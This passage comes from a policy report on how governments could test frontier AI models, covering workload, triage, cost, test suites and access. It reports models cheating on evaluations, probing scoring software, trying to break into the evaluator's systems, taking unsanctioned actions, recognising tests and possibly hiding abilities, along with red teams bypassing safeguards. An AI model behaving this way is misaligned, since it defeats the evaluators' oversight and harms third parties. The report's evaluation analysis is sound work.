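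Two other bills make the workload easier to estimate. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would require the Energy Department to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. On Kumar and Manning's medians, the department would have had to test 17 new models in 2026 and would have to test 34 in 2028. The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would have the NSA review a covered model before its first release and again before deployment after a substantial modification, so the workload depends on what "substantial" means.

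### What multiplies the tests

New versions are probably the largest multiplier. Developers update their models several times a year, and an update can change test results as much as one did for Claude Mythos Preview. A law can limit retests by counting only modifications above a set size, as the EU guidelines do with a threshold of a third of the original training compute. A regulator using such a threshold will skip some updates that deserve a test, but testing every update would mean spending most of its time on trivial ones.

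Safeguards change even more often than models do. A developer can add a filter or rewrite a refusal rule in days without further training, which changes the model's protection but not its abilities. Testing will itself lead to some of these changes. Under the American AI Security Act, deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations, and somebody has to check that the fixes work. AISI has found a way round the safeguards of every system it has examined, so a testing body should expect to recommend fixes often.

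Abilities and safeguards also need separate tests. Evaluators want a version of the model that refuses as little as possible when they measure its abilities, because refusals hide what it can do. They need the version that customers will use to test how well the safeguards hold. Counting these tests as two evaluations, rather than one evaluation with two parts, can double the apparent workload without changing the work. In the calculation below, one full evaluation includes both parts.

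The number of tests also depends on the stages at which the law requires them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed on 30 November that the law should require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model and before it uses one internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). With a test before release, each model would be assessed three times. The first assessment would take place before the model exists, so it could cover only the developer's plans and earlier models, and it should take less work than the others.

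There is a good argument for testing models before internal use. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Hugging Face break-in began during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a test just before release would have come too late. But developers use many unfinished versions internally, most of which never reach the public, so a strict rule could require several times as many tests. Requiring a test only before a model's first wide use inside the company would avoid many of these extra tests, though it might also have missed the model in the break-in, which was still being tested.

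Multiplying all these factors together overstates the number of tests needed. A new filter does not require another test of abilities, and a model that passed a test before internal use may need only a short check before release if nothing has changed. Multiplying 15 models by three versions, three stages and two kinds of test gives 270 tests a year, many of which would repeat work the testing body had just done.

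Foreign open-weight models add work regardless of the domestic legal threshold. The testing body gets no notice of their release and no help from their developers, and it cannot prevent the release. Testing safeguards is less important than it is for other models, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further to remove them. Since nobody can withdraw the model later, testing its abilities is more important. The testing body also has to find for itself the modified versions that other companies publish.

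### Deciding which models get a full evaluation

Fully evaluating every version would waste most of the effort, so a testing body needs to give each model or version a screening test and fully evaluate only some of them.

The most obvious reason to evaluate a model fully is a high screening score. The testing body can set a threshold in advance, such as the score of the weakest model that has already proved worrying, and fully evaluate any model above it. It should also fully evaluate new kinds of model, such as one trained by an unfamiliar method, because evaluators designed the screening tests for older models. Weak evidence from the developer is another reason. The government has less to find out when a company submits detailed results, including its failed attempts to elicit dangerous abilities, than when it submits a page of benchmark scores. Taking this evidence into account also gives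 developers a reason to test properly, since good evidence may spare them a longer examination.

The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 is in effect a screening test that measures only hacking. It could therefore miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but good at biology. The NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the government can catch mistakes, and it proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards. Publishing the threshold score would be simpler, but a developer could then tune a model to score just below it.

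A screening test is most likely to go wrong by eliciting too little of a model's capability. Mythos Preview was still improving after 100 million tokens, and a short automated test will usually stop far earlier. The testing body can allow for this by setting the threshold for full evaluation well below the capability level that concerns it, but it will then send more harmless models to full evaluation.

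Gradual change is easier to overlook. If the body compares each version only with the one before it, five small improvements can add up to a new model without prompting a full evaluation. Comparing each version with the last one it fully evaluated solves this with almost no extra work. A model that recognises a test and performs below its ability is harder to deal with. A short standard test is probably easier to recognise than a long and varied one, so triage is weakest against the models that would be most worrying.

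### An illustrative year

This calculation starts from 15 covered models, close to Kumar and Manning's median for a relative threshold. All other figures are illustrative assumptions, since no testing body has published the rates.

| Source of work | Assumption | Screening tests | Full evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New covered models | 15, of which two thirds go on to a full evaluation | 15 | 10 |
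| Later versions | 2 per model, of which one in five goes on | 30 | 6 |
| Foreign open-weight models outside the rule | 5, of which 2 go on | 5 | 2 |
| Changed safeguards on released models | 10 a year, short test only | 10 | 0 |
| Retests after a fix | One third of the 18 evaluations above, at half the work each | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 60 | 21 |

Fifteen covered models thus require 60 screening tests and the equivalent of 21 full evaluations. Without triage, all 50 models and versions would need a full evaluation, and retests would bring the total to about 58. Triage cuts full evaluation work by nearly two thirds in this example, which is a strong reason to use it despite its weaknesses.

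The result is sensitive to the assumptions. With four later versions per model instead of two, there are 90 screening tests and 28 full evaluations. Requiring tests of new models before internal use as well as before release, with the same triage each time, gives 75 screening tests and 33 full evaluations. The number of models matters more than either change. If 35 models cross the threshold, the top of Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for 2028, the body would have to run 120 screening tests and about 46 full evaluations.

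The body should also check its own screening by fully evaluating a few models that passed, though it will not learn much from one year of these checks. In the example, 32 models and versions pass the screening. If two of them are dangerous and the body picks four of the 32 at random, it has only about a 24% chance of picking at least one of the dangerous ones. It would have to pool results from several years, or from several countries' institutes, to learn how often its screening fails.

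### When required tests outrun capacity

Suppose the body in this example can complete only 15 full evaluations a year. After one year it has a backlog of six, and a model joining the queue waits about five months. After two years the wait is nearly ten months. AISI estimated in February that the hacking abilities of AI models double in under five months. At that rate, the evaluators would be testing models that newer ones had already overtaken.

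The effect of a late test depends on the law. If a developer cannot release a model without approval, as under the MONITOR Act, the release waits. The American AI Security Act instead gives the government 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, and permits deployment if the review is still unfinished. Under such a rule, an agency with half the staff it needs would let many models through without a finished review. The Institute for Security and Technology said of an earlier federal proposal that its testing requirement would bind only in proportion to the capacity of the Commerce Department's centre.

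A deadline also gives the agency a reason to shorten its tests. It could replace full evaluations with screening tests, meet every deadline, and publish excellent figures. This may be worse than openly missing deadlines, because the public would believe that the government had examined models it had barely looked at. Developers could add to the pressure by supplying access or documents late, unless the time limit starts only when the agency has everything it needs.

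Delaying releases also has drawbacks. Five Democratic senators complained in August that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting models could push customers towards Chinese open-weight ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They objected to an opaque process and wanted a statutory one, but a long queue for testing could have the same effect. The agency would then have more reason to test the Chinese models, which could make the queue longer.

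A testing backlog is a poor substitute for a rule that sets a delay, even for people who would welcome one. A backlog delays models according to when they arrived and how busy the agency is, so a harmless model could wait for months behind a dangerous one. Amodei's proposals include a possible rule of this kind, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

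The date a duty starts affects the risk of an early backlog. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues criticise as a very long wait given the pace of AI, but the delay would give the government time to hire. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department start testing within 90 days. Any change to the bill's 10^26 line would need Congress's approval, so the department could not quickly reduce its workload by raising the line.

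A better rule would probably let a model that had passed the screening test go ahead when the deadline ran out, and make one that had failed wait for its full evaluation. In the example, the 32 models and versions that pass could go ahead by the deadline even if the agency was slow, and only the 18 that gave evaluators a reason to look more closely could be delayed past it. The agency would still need a way to stop a model that passed the screening by mistake. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model, starting almost as soon as the bill became law.

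## What one evaluation takes in work, time and computing

The example agency has to run 60 screening tests and 21 full evaluations each year. No government institute has published how many hours its staff spend on an evaluation, but AISI and CAISI have described their procedures, running times and some of their costs, which is enough for a rough estimate.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, gives the fullest account of what an evaluation takes. AISI planned to start with a light, automated test that takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results suggested a relevant increase in ability, evaluators would spend another one to two weeks on manual elicitation and some expert attacks. They would do several weeks of intensive testing only after a large jump in ability or a worrying result. The light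 test is roughly a screening test, and the later stages together make up a full evaluation. AISI called this scheme an ideal it was still working towards, so the durations are closer to targets than to measurements.

### Preparation and elicitation

Evaluators do much of the work before they have the model. They decide which risks to examine and who might cause the harm and how, then choose tests that fit. AISI also writes down its methods and the kinds of claim the results could support, and drafts the report in advance. This preregistration makes it harder to reinterpret a test after seeing the scores, and saves time when a release is close. Research directors and outside advisers review the plan. Most of the plan can be reused, so the tenth model should need much less preparation than the first.

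The number of specialists needed depends on the risks covered. In December 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model on biology, hacking, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both institutes supplied engineers, scientists and subject specialists, who had to finish within a limited period of access (US AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*).

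CAISI relied more on automated tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It ran nine capability benchmarks, which included 41 vulnerabilities in a browser engine, 489 software problems and 143 competition mathematics problems. It also tried 31 public attacks that hijack an AI agent through emails, calendar entries or documents, and tested the model's safeguards with 30 malicious hacking requests and a set of biology questions.

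Engineers then have to get the model working properly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it rented and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out mistakes in the set-up. Without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower.

The purpose of elicitation is to find that kind of improvement. Evaluators can vary the prompts, settings and tools, train the model further on similar tasks, and look for ways round its refusals. Software can try many prompts quickly, but a person usually has to work out what is holding the model back. AISI uses separate tasks for elicitation and scoring to avoid tuning the model to the test. Elicitation has no natural stopping point, so how much a model gets often depends on the deadline.

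### Running the tasks and reading the transcripts

Running the tasks is the most automated step. AISI and CAISI both use Inspect, an open-source program from AISI that gives the model its tools, records what it does and scores the result. In a comparison of open and closed models that included GLM-5.2, AISI ran 70 hacking tasks five times each, or 350 attempts per model. An engineer can start these together and deal with the failures.

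Long tasks take more planning. Claude Opus 4.6 took about 10 hours to make one attempt at AISI's simulated corporate network, with a limit of 100 million tokens (Bowley, 2026, *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*). Ten such attempts can finish overnight if run in parallel but take more than four days if run one after another, so a developer's cap on usage can add days to a test. Somebody also has to watch the runs, because agents in one routine AISI test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*).

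The scores still need checking against the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a check of 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. It called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, often to enter a refusal. Its score was therefore weak evidence of whether it could do the tasks it refused, and AISI would have missed this by looking only at the pass rate.

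Reading every transcript is rarely practical. Many of the transcripts AISI's researchers studied ran to more than 10,000 words. If that were the average, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 12 working weeks to read a single model's 710 transcripts. The researchers instead read a sample, looked for odd patterns in length and tool use, and then searched the text with keywords and a language model.

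### Attacks on safeguards, human studies and the report

Testing safeguards takes a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The New York Times watched four AISI experts get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. They first asked in various ways, then used an algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts. AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

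The time AISI needed to find a general bypass of a model's safeguards rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, according to the UK government. Another rise of that size would turn six hours of work into 240, or six working weeks. This work will probably grow as developers get better at protecting their models, though better automated attacks could offset some of the increase.

Red-team experts also need subject knowledge. OpenAI describes the AISI team that attacked its biological safeguards as a mix of AI attack specialists and biosecurity experts. The team reported more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed two separate flaws that CAISI had found in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Developers can therefore issue fixes faster than evaluators can retest them.

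Human comparison studies are slower still. Evaluators give one group of people an AI model and another group only ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare how well they do on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. These studies provide the most direct evidence of whether a model helps people do harm, but they require recruiting, careful design and analysis. A study of AI persuasion that AISI published in 2025 had over 76,000 participants, a scale nobody could repeat for every model. AISI instead uses human studies to learn what level of ability should cause concern, then tracks that ability with automated tests that take less work.

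The last step is to review the findings, write them up and discuss them with the developer. AISI shares some of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so its staff also have to decide who may see what. Publication can take a while after testing ends. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. The published report includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so editing evidently continued for at least nine days after the assessment was complete.

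### An estimate in person-weeks

The figures below are estimates that combine the published durations with assumed team sizes. They are for a full evaluation in about four risk areas, including safeguards, by a body that already has its test suites. The estimate for the attack on safeguards, for example, uses an assumed team of four people working for one to three weeks.

| Step | Who does it | Person-weeks | How much software can do |
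|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping and preregistration | Research leads, risk specialists | 2–4 | Little, but plans are reusable |
| Set-up and checks | Engineers | 1–3 | Most |
| Elicitation | Researchers in each risk area | 4–12 | Some |
| Running and scoring tasks | Engineers | 1–3 | Nearly all |
| Reading transcripts | Researchers, subject experts | 3–8 | Most, with human checks |
| Attack on safeguards | Red team, subject experts | 4–12 | Some |
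| Review, report and feedback | Research leads, reviewers | 3–8 | Some |
| Total | | 18–50 | |

A new human study would require additional work. A screening test should take one or two people one to two weeks (1–4 person-weeks), with the lower end more likely once the set-up is routine.

The GLM-5.2 assessment is only a weak check on the total. CAISI did not publish its team size, but five to eight people working full time for three weeks would have spent 15 to 24 person-weeks. That is near the bottom of the range, which seems about right for an assessment that relied mainly on automated tests and did not need a developer's cooperation. The range is wide mainly because elicitation and attacks on safeguards can take almost any amount of effort.

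### What a small computing budget hides

The time and money needed to run the tasks depend on how long evaluators let the model work. Most tests stop an agent after a set number of tokens. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that these limits can make a model look much weaker than it is.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), sets out the methods. The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 398 tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model had ten attempts at every task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were right. That makes nearly 24,000 attempts, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens each. When a transcript grew too long for the model to read, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. The researchers added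 earlier AISI results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and for five models on the corporate network, with a limit of 100 million.

The evaluators recorded when each attempt first succeeded, so they could use a single set of runs at the highest budget to see which successes a lower budget would have missed. This gives a curve of success against budget, instead of a single score, with little extra computing, provided the model would work at the same pace if it expected a lower budget.

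Raising the token limit had the largest effect in hacking. AISI measures hacking ability by a model's time horizon, defined here as how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. Models solved around 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. No model completed the corporate network task with fewer than 30 million.

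The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the hacking horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days at the lower budget but every 40 to 50 days at the higher one, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. An agency that tests at the lower budget may therefore underestimate the current model and test the next one too late.

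More computing helps on some tasks far more than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of about 12 percentage points on hard mathematics when they raised the usual budget tenfold, but only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark after a far larger increase. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. On software tasks, AISI reports a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of about one point or less beyond the upper end of the budgets that testers already use. Software tests with a large token budget therefore probably already capture most of the gain.

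The study used one simple set-up for all the models, so specialised tools might well have raised the scores further. In practice, a testing body should devote a lot of computing to long agent tasks and much less to question-and-answer tests. Evaluators also have to explain how they count the tokens in their budgets. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a million "weighted" tokens per hacking challenge in one suite, and its formula gives text the model rereads 2% of the weight of text it writes. A million weighted tokens can equal tens of millions of ordinary ones, so the figure is not directly comparable with AISI's.

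### The price of repeated attempts

Long attempts cost less than their token counts suggest, probably because most of the tokens are text the model rereads at each step. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts at the institute's hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Bowley reports that the best 100-million-token attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80, and that Claude Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token. The table applies these prices to one long task and assumes that every attempt uses its whole budget.

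| Tokens per attempt | 1 attempt, Opus 4.6 price | 10 attempts, Opus 4.6 price | 10 attempts, Mythos Preview price | 100 attempts, Mythos Preview price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $2 | $20 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 10 million | $8 | $80 | $400 | $4,000 |
| 50 million | $40 | $400 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 100 million | $80 | $800 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 billion | $800 | $8,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |

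The billion-token row is plausible. AISI cites a test by Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to that many tokens to rebuild existing software.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of about one in four. On the corporate network, the rise from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck, although the newer version also completed a simulation that the older one had failed. Estimating a success rate to within 10 percentage points can take nearly 100 attempts, which would cost about $40,000 at the Mythos Preview price.

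For most purposes, an agency does not need that precision on every task. Running AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times each would cost about $3,600 at its average of $10 an attempt, or $18,000 at five times that price. Either amount is probably less than the cost of staff time in a full evaluation. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that, according to AISI, adds attempts where a result is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough.

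However, computing may not stay cheap relative to staff. AISI found that success rates rise by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much computing as the last. Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI estimates that a task that takes a human ten times as long needs five to ten times as many. If the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, an agency would need three to six times as many tokens per attempt each year. At the faster rate, a doubling every 40 to 50 days, it would need at least thirty times as many. Falling prices would offset some of this, and AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

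### Why test suites wear out

The work described so far must be repeated for every model, but a body hopes to build its test suite only once. Specialists have to invent the tasks, build the simulated systems, write the scoring rules and find out how people perform. Even repairing an existing suite can take months, as it did when OpenAI paid software engineers to remove faulty problems from SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark.

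A test suite stops being useful once the best models can do almost all of it. A model that scores 99% might be slightly or vastly better than one that scores 97%, and the test can't show which. On four of the nine ability benchmarks in CAISI's assessment, all five models listed scored above 90%. CAISI had built three of those four from recent mathematics competitions. AISI's two simulated networks were also new when models began to complete them.

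How long a new suite stays useful depends on how much harder its tasks are than what models can already do. Suppose its longest task takes a human ten times as long as the current time horizon. The horizon would reach that length after doubling a little over three times, which would take about 16 months at AISI's February rate, or 5 months if it doubles every 45 days. AISI has warned that these trends are not forecasts. Still, an agency that takes a year to build a suite could find that models can already do many of its tasks by the time it is finished.

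Cheating also ruins tests. AISI defines it as any shortcut that is outside a task's scope or breaks its rules, whether or not the model means to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat in the hacking tests it analysed. The detected rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers that were not the target or probed the scoring software. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

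Most attempts at cheating probably do not affect the final score. Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, searched the centre's old transcripts for solutions reached by cheating. They found such solutions in 0.3% or less of the transcripts on two well-known benchmarks, but in 4.8% on an internal one, where models had crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. These are minimum figures. AISI says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected its published results, but the checks slow its work. Cheating did significantly affect the research organisation METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

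It is harder to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. An agent that AISI had placed in an isolated test environment identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating the agent, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. The clues can be very small. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) notes that error messages in one published test showed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Evaluators can remove such clues, but they have to find them first, and a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well or hide what it can do.

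For these reasons, part of the work of building a test suite has to be repeated every year. Suppose a suite has 70 tasks and each takes one person-week to build, which is a guess and probably low for a simulated network. If the suite lasts two years and the agency runs 21 full evaluations a year, building it adds less than two person-weeks to each evaluation. If it lasts one year and the agency runs only ten, it adds seven. With a suite like this for each of four risk areas, the second case would add 28 person-weeks per evaluation, as much work as many of the evaluations themselves take.

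Outdated tests still have some value. CAISI uses a statistical method from school examinations that jointly estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model's chance of success on a task depends on the gap between the two, so CAISI can place models on one scale even if it gave them different tests. Its overall scale uses 15 benchmarks and 35 models, including results from benchmarks it no longer highlights. An agency can therefore replace a suite without losing its record of progress, as long as it runs some models on both the old and new tests.

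### How much of the work AI can do

AI saves the most labour in reading transcripts. CAISI decided that it could not manually check every evaluation transcript for cheating. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that CAISI gives each transcript to three AI reviewers, with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each reviewer gives a score, a reason and the relevant message numbers, and CAISI combines the scores.

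By a rough calculation, an AI reviewer could cut the time a person spends reading the 710 transcripts from about 12 weeks to about two and a half. If 10% of the transcripts contain cheating, and the AI reviewer catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags about 99. The person would read all of those, plus 50 of the others as a check. The AI reviewer is less helpful with rare behaviour. If only 3 transcripts in 1,000 contain a successful cheat, the same error rate produces about 50 false alarms per 1,000 transcripts.

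The error rates in this example are assumptions, and an agency would have to measure its own. Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, CAISI and METR, recommend comparing an AI reviewer's labels with human ones on a varied sample, including transcripts the reviewer did not flag. They found that AI reviewers sometimes start doing the task instead of grading it, or report something that is not there. Agencies have to repeat the comparison whenever they change the reviewer's model. Some AI graders also favour their own output or that of similar models, which is a problem for an agency whose best available reviewer may come from the company it is testing. Using models from several developers helps, but agencies still need the human-labelled sample.

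AI can also do some of the attack work. CAISI used an automated system to search for ways to hijack GLM-5.2, and in February 2026 AISI announced a technique that produces general attacks on the best-defended models. These tools can try far more variations than a person can. A subject expert still has to judge whether the dangerous answers they extract are correct, because a useless recipe does not help anyone build a weapon.

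There is less published evidence about building tests. Coding agents can presumably write variations of a task and much of the software around it, and they are good at finding faults. Floyd reports in *Ten Lines of Code Scored 100%. One Agent Broke Eight Benchmarks* that a Berkeley team used one automated agent to get perfect scores on six of eight popular benchmarks without solving the tasks. An agency could run the same kind of attack on its own suite before using it. But it should not let AI both write and approve the tasks, because a hidden fault in a task can make every model look weak, or look strong if the fault is a shortcut.

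People would still do most of the work in an evaluation even if software completely took over set-up, running and transcript reading. The estimate would fall from 18–50 person-weeks to 13–36. Elicitation and attacks on safeguards would make up well over half of the remaining work, and testers can always use more time on those steps.

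## Getting access to models and a secure place to test them

The estimate of 18 to 50 person-weeks assumes that evaluators have a suitable version of the model and a safe place to run it. Before a model is public, evaluators can get it only if the developer agrees or is legally required to provide it. How much the developer provides limits what a test can show.

### Levels of access

The table lists levels of access from least to most. Developers can mix the levels, for instance by allowing fine-tuning (further training of the finished model) while hiding the model's reasoning.

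| Access | What evaluators can learn | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the model behaves for customers, and whether its safeguards hold | An account and money for usage |
| Version with reduced safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | The developer's trust, restricted accounts, an isolated test environment |
| Visible reasoning | Why the model failed or cheated, and whether it recognised the test | Time to read the reasoning, and usually a promise of confidentiality |
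| Permission to fine-tune | What further training would bring out, and whether safeguards survive it | Training data, specialist engineers, more computing |
| The model's weights | What happens inside the model as it works | Advanced chips and a site that is secure against theft |

A model's public interface is suitable for testing its safeguards, because criminals would use it too, but not for testing its abilities. Some models have no public interface; ITPro reported that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners.

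A developer can help evaluators measure a model's abilities by supplying a version that refuses less, or by switching off its classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had no such protections when they completed AISI's hardest simulated network, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI still called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same point about evaluations in general: a success sets a lower bound by proving that the model has an ability, but a failure does much less to prove that the ability is missing. Better access raises the lower bound but does not establish an upper one.

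Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can help evaluators tell whether a model could not do a task or chose not to. However, the text is not a reliable account of the model's reasoning, because it may leave out things that influenced the answer.

By fine-tuning a model, testers can see what a determined user could make of it after stealing or downloading it. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it. When the UK government founded AISI, it listed secure fine-tuning among the tools the institute might build. The fine-tuning needs to be secure because developers normally fine-tune closed models on their own servers, where they could see a government's training data.

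A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so evaluators can use every level of access without asking the developer. They may also have more testing to do, because developers have seldom tested these models in suitable ways. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models. The testing of only one family followed all four approaches the paper proposes, and the testing of most families followed none.

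Evaluators can probably do most of a full evaluation of a closed model using a version with reduced safeguards and visible reasoning. They have the strongest case for holding the weights when they suspect that the model is hiding what it can do, or when they need to fine-tune it on secret data.

### Access by agreement and by law

AISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft under voluntary agreements. Good relations can bring access that a company might resist giving under a legal order, and a company that is only obeying an order has little reason to offer more than it specifies. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (Whittaker, 2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes deep access to their systems for work on safeguards. AISI has also attacked the monitors that developers use internally.

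But voluntary access can end for reasons unrelated to the institute or the developer. In September, the White House reportedly asked companies to hold back new models, and AISI regained access only after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had already launched the models, so if the reports are right, AISI had no chance to influence their release.

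The American testing centre is in a stronger position because its government can restrict a developer's exports, as it did with Anthropic in June. By May 2026, five developers had agreements, including four of the five American companies that account for most of Epoch AI's list of large models. The fifth, Meta, had none, and a voluntary system has no good way to deal with a large developer that stays out.

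Evaluators who depend on developers' goodwill for access also have a reason to be gentle. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the hope of future access can sway evaluators, and that the independence guidelines of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, cannot prevent this. The paper criticises private evaluators, but a public body without legal powers has the same incentive. Some evidence suggests that AISI has resisted it. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and by 1 December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra as well. But this is one case, and outsiders cannot see what an institute decides not to publish.

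The AI Office should be less exposed to this pressure, because it has had enforceable powers over developers since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Those powers are weaker when a developer does not offer a model in the EU, or when its government forbids it to share the model. A company facing both a European fine and an American export ban would probably comply with the ban.

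### Europe's wait for Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models showed how much access can depend on negotiation. AISI tested the first one, Mythos Preview, before Anthropic announced it in April 2026, but the EU had no access. In May the EU obtained OpenAI's cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. Late that month Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

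The two sides then spent more than three months settling what kind of access ENISA would get. In June, it was still undecided how much Anthropic could see of European systems while the EU used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Anthropic had also told the Commission that it needed permission from the US government, Mint reported. The White House then restricted foreign access to Mythos, and foreign institutions' access remained uncertain even after it eased the restrictions. The AI Office and its outside evaluators also had trouble getting access to Mythos and some other frontier models, The Next Web reported.

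On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra. ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier. There is no public sign that this had changed by early December.

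The Commission credited ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The AI Office's new powers had been in force for over five weeks by then and may have helped, but nothing public suggests that the office used them. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so its access does not show whether the AI Office can get a model when it wants to check a developer's claims.

The European Commission has promised a "blueprint" for structured access by the end of 2026, but did not appear to have published it by early December. The Commission's action plan also includes a secure testing platform, due in the last quarter of 2026, and an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan* (2026).

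The blueprint may do little for government testing, even once it is published. It will set conditions under which public and private organisations can use advanced models for cybersecurity, as The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* (2026) explains. That could help a hospital or a power company find flaws in its own systems, but judging whether a model is safe to release is a different task. The evaluation capacity is more relevant because the Commission intends it to support the AI Office, but it will still need access to models.

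### When a government has to host the model

For most tests, the model can run on the developer's servers and receive tasks over a secure connection, so the government does not need its own copy. A government needs to host the model itself when its methods require the weights and it does not want to work on the developer's machines, or when the questions are too secret for the developer to see. The Federation of American Scientists gives tests on nuclear weapons design as an example.

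The federation's proposal for a larger American testing centre cites an estimate that verifying and evaluating frontier models would require a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips. That is at most about a thirtieth of the 16,000 chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

A rough calculation suggests the estimate is still reasonable. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 80-gigabyte chips. A cluster of 128 such chips could hold three copies and one of 512 could hold fourteen, or somewhat fewer because running the model also takes memory. Developers of closed models rarely publish their size, so an agency would want spare capacity.

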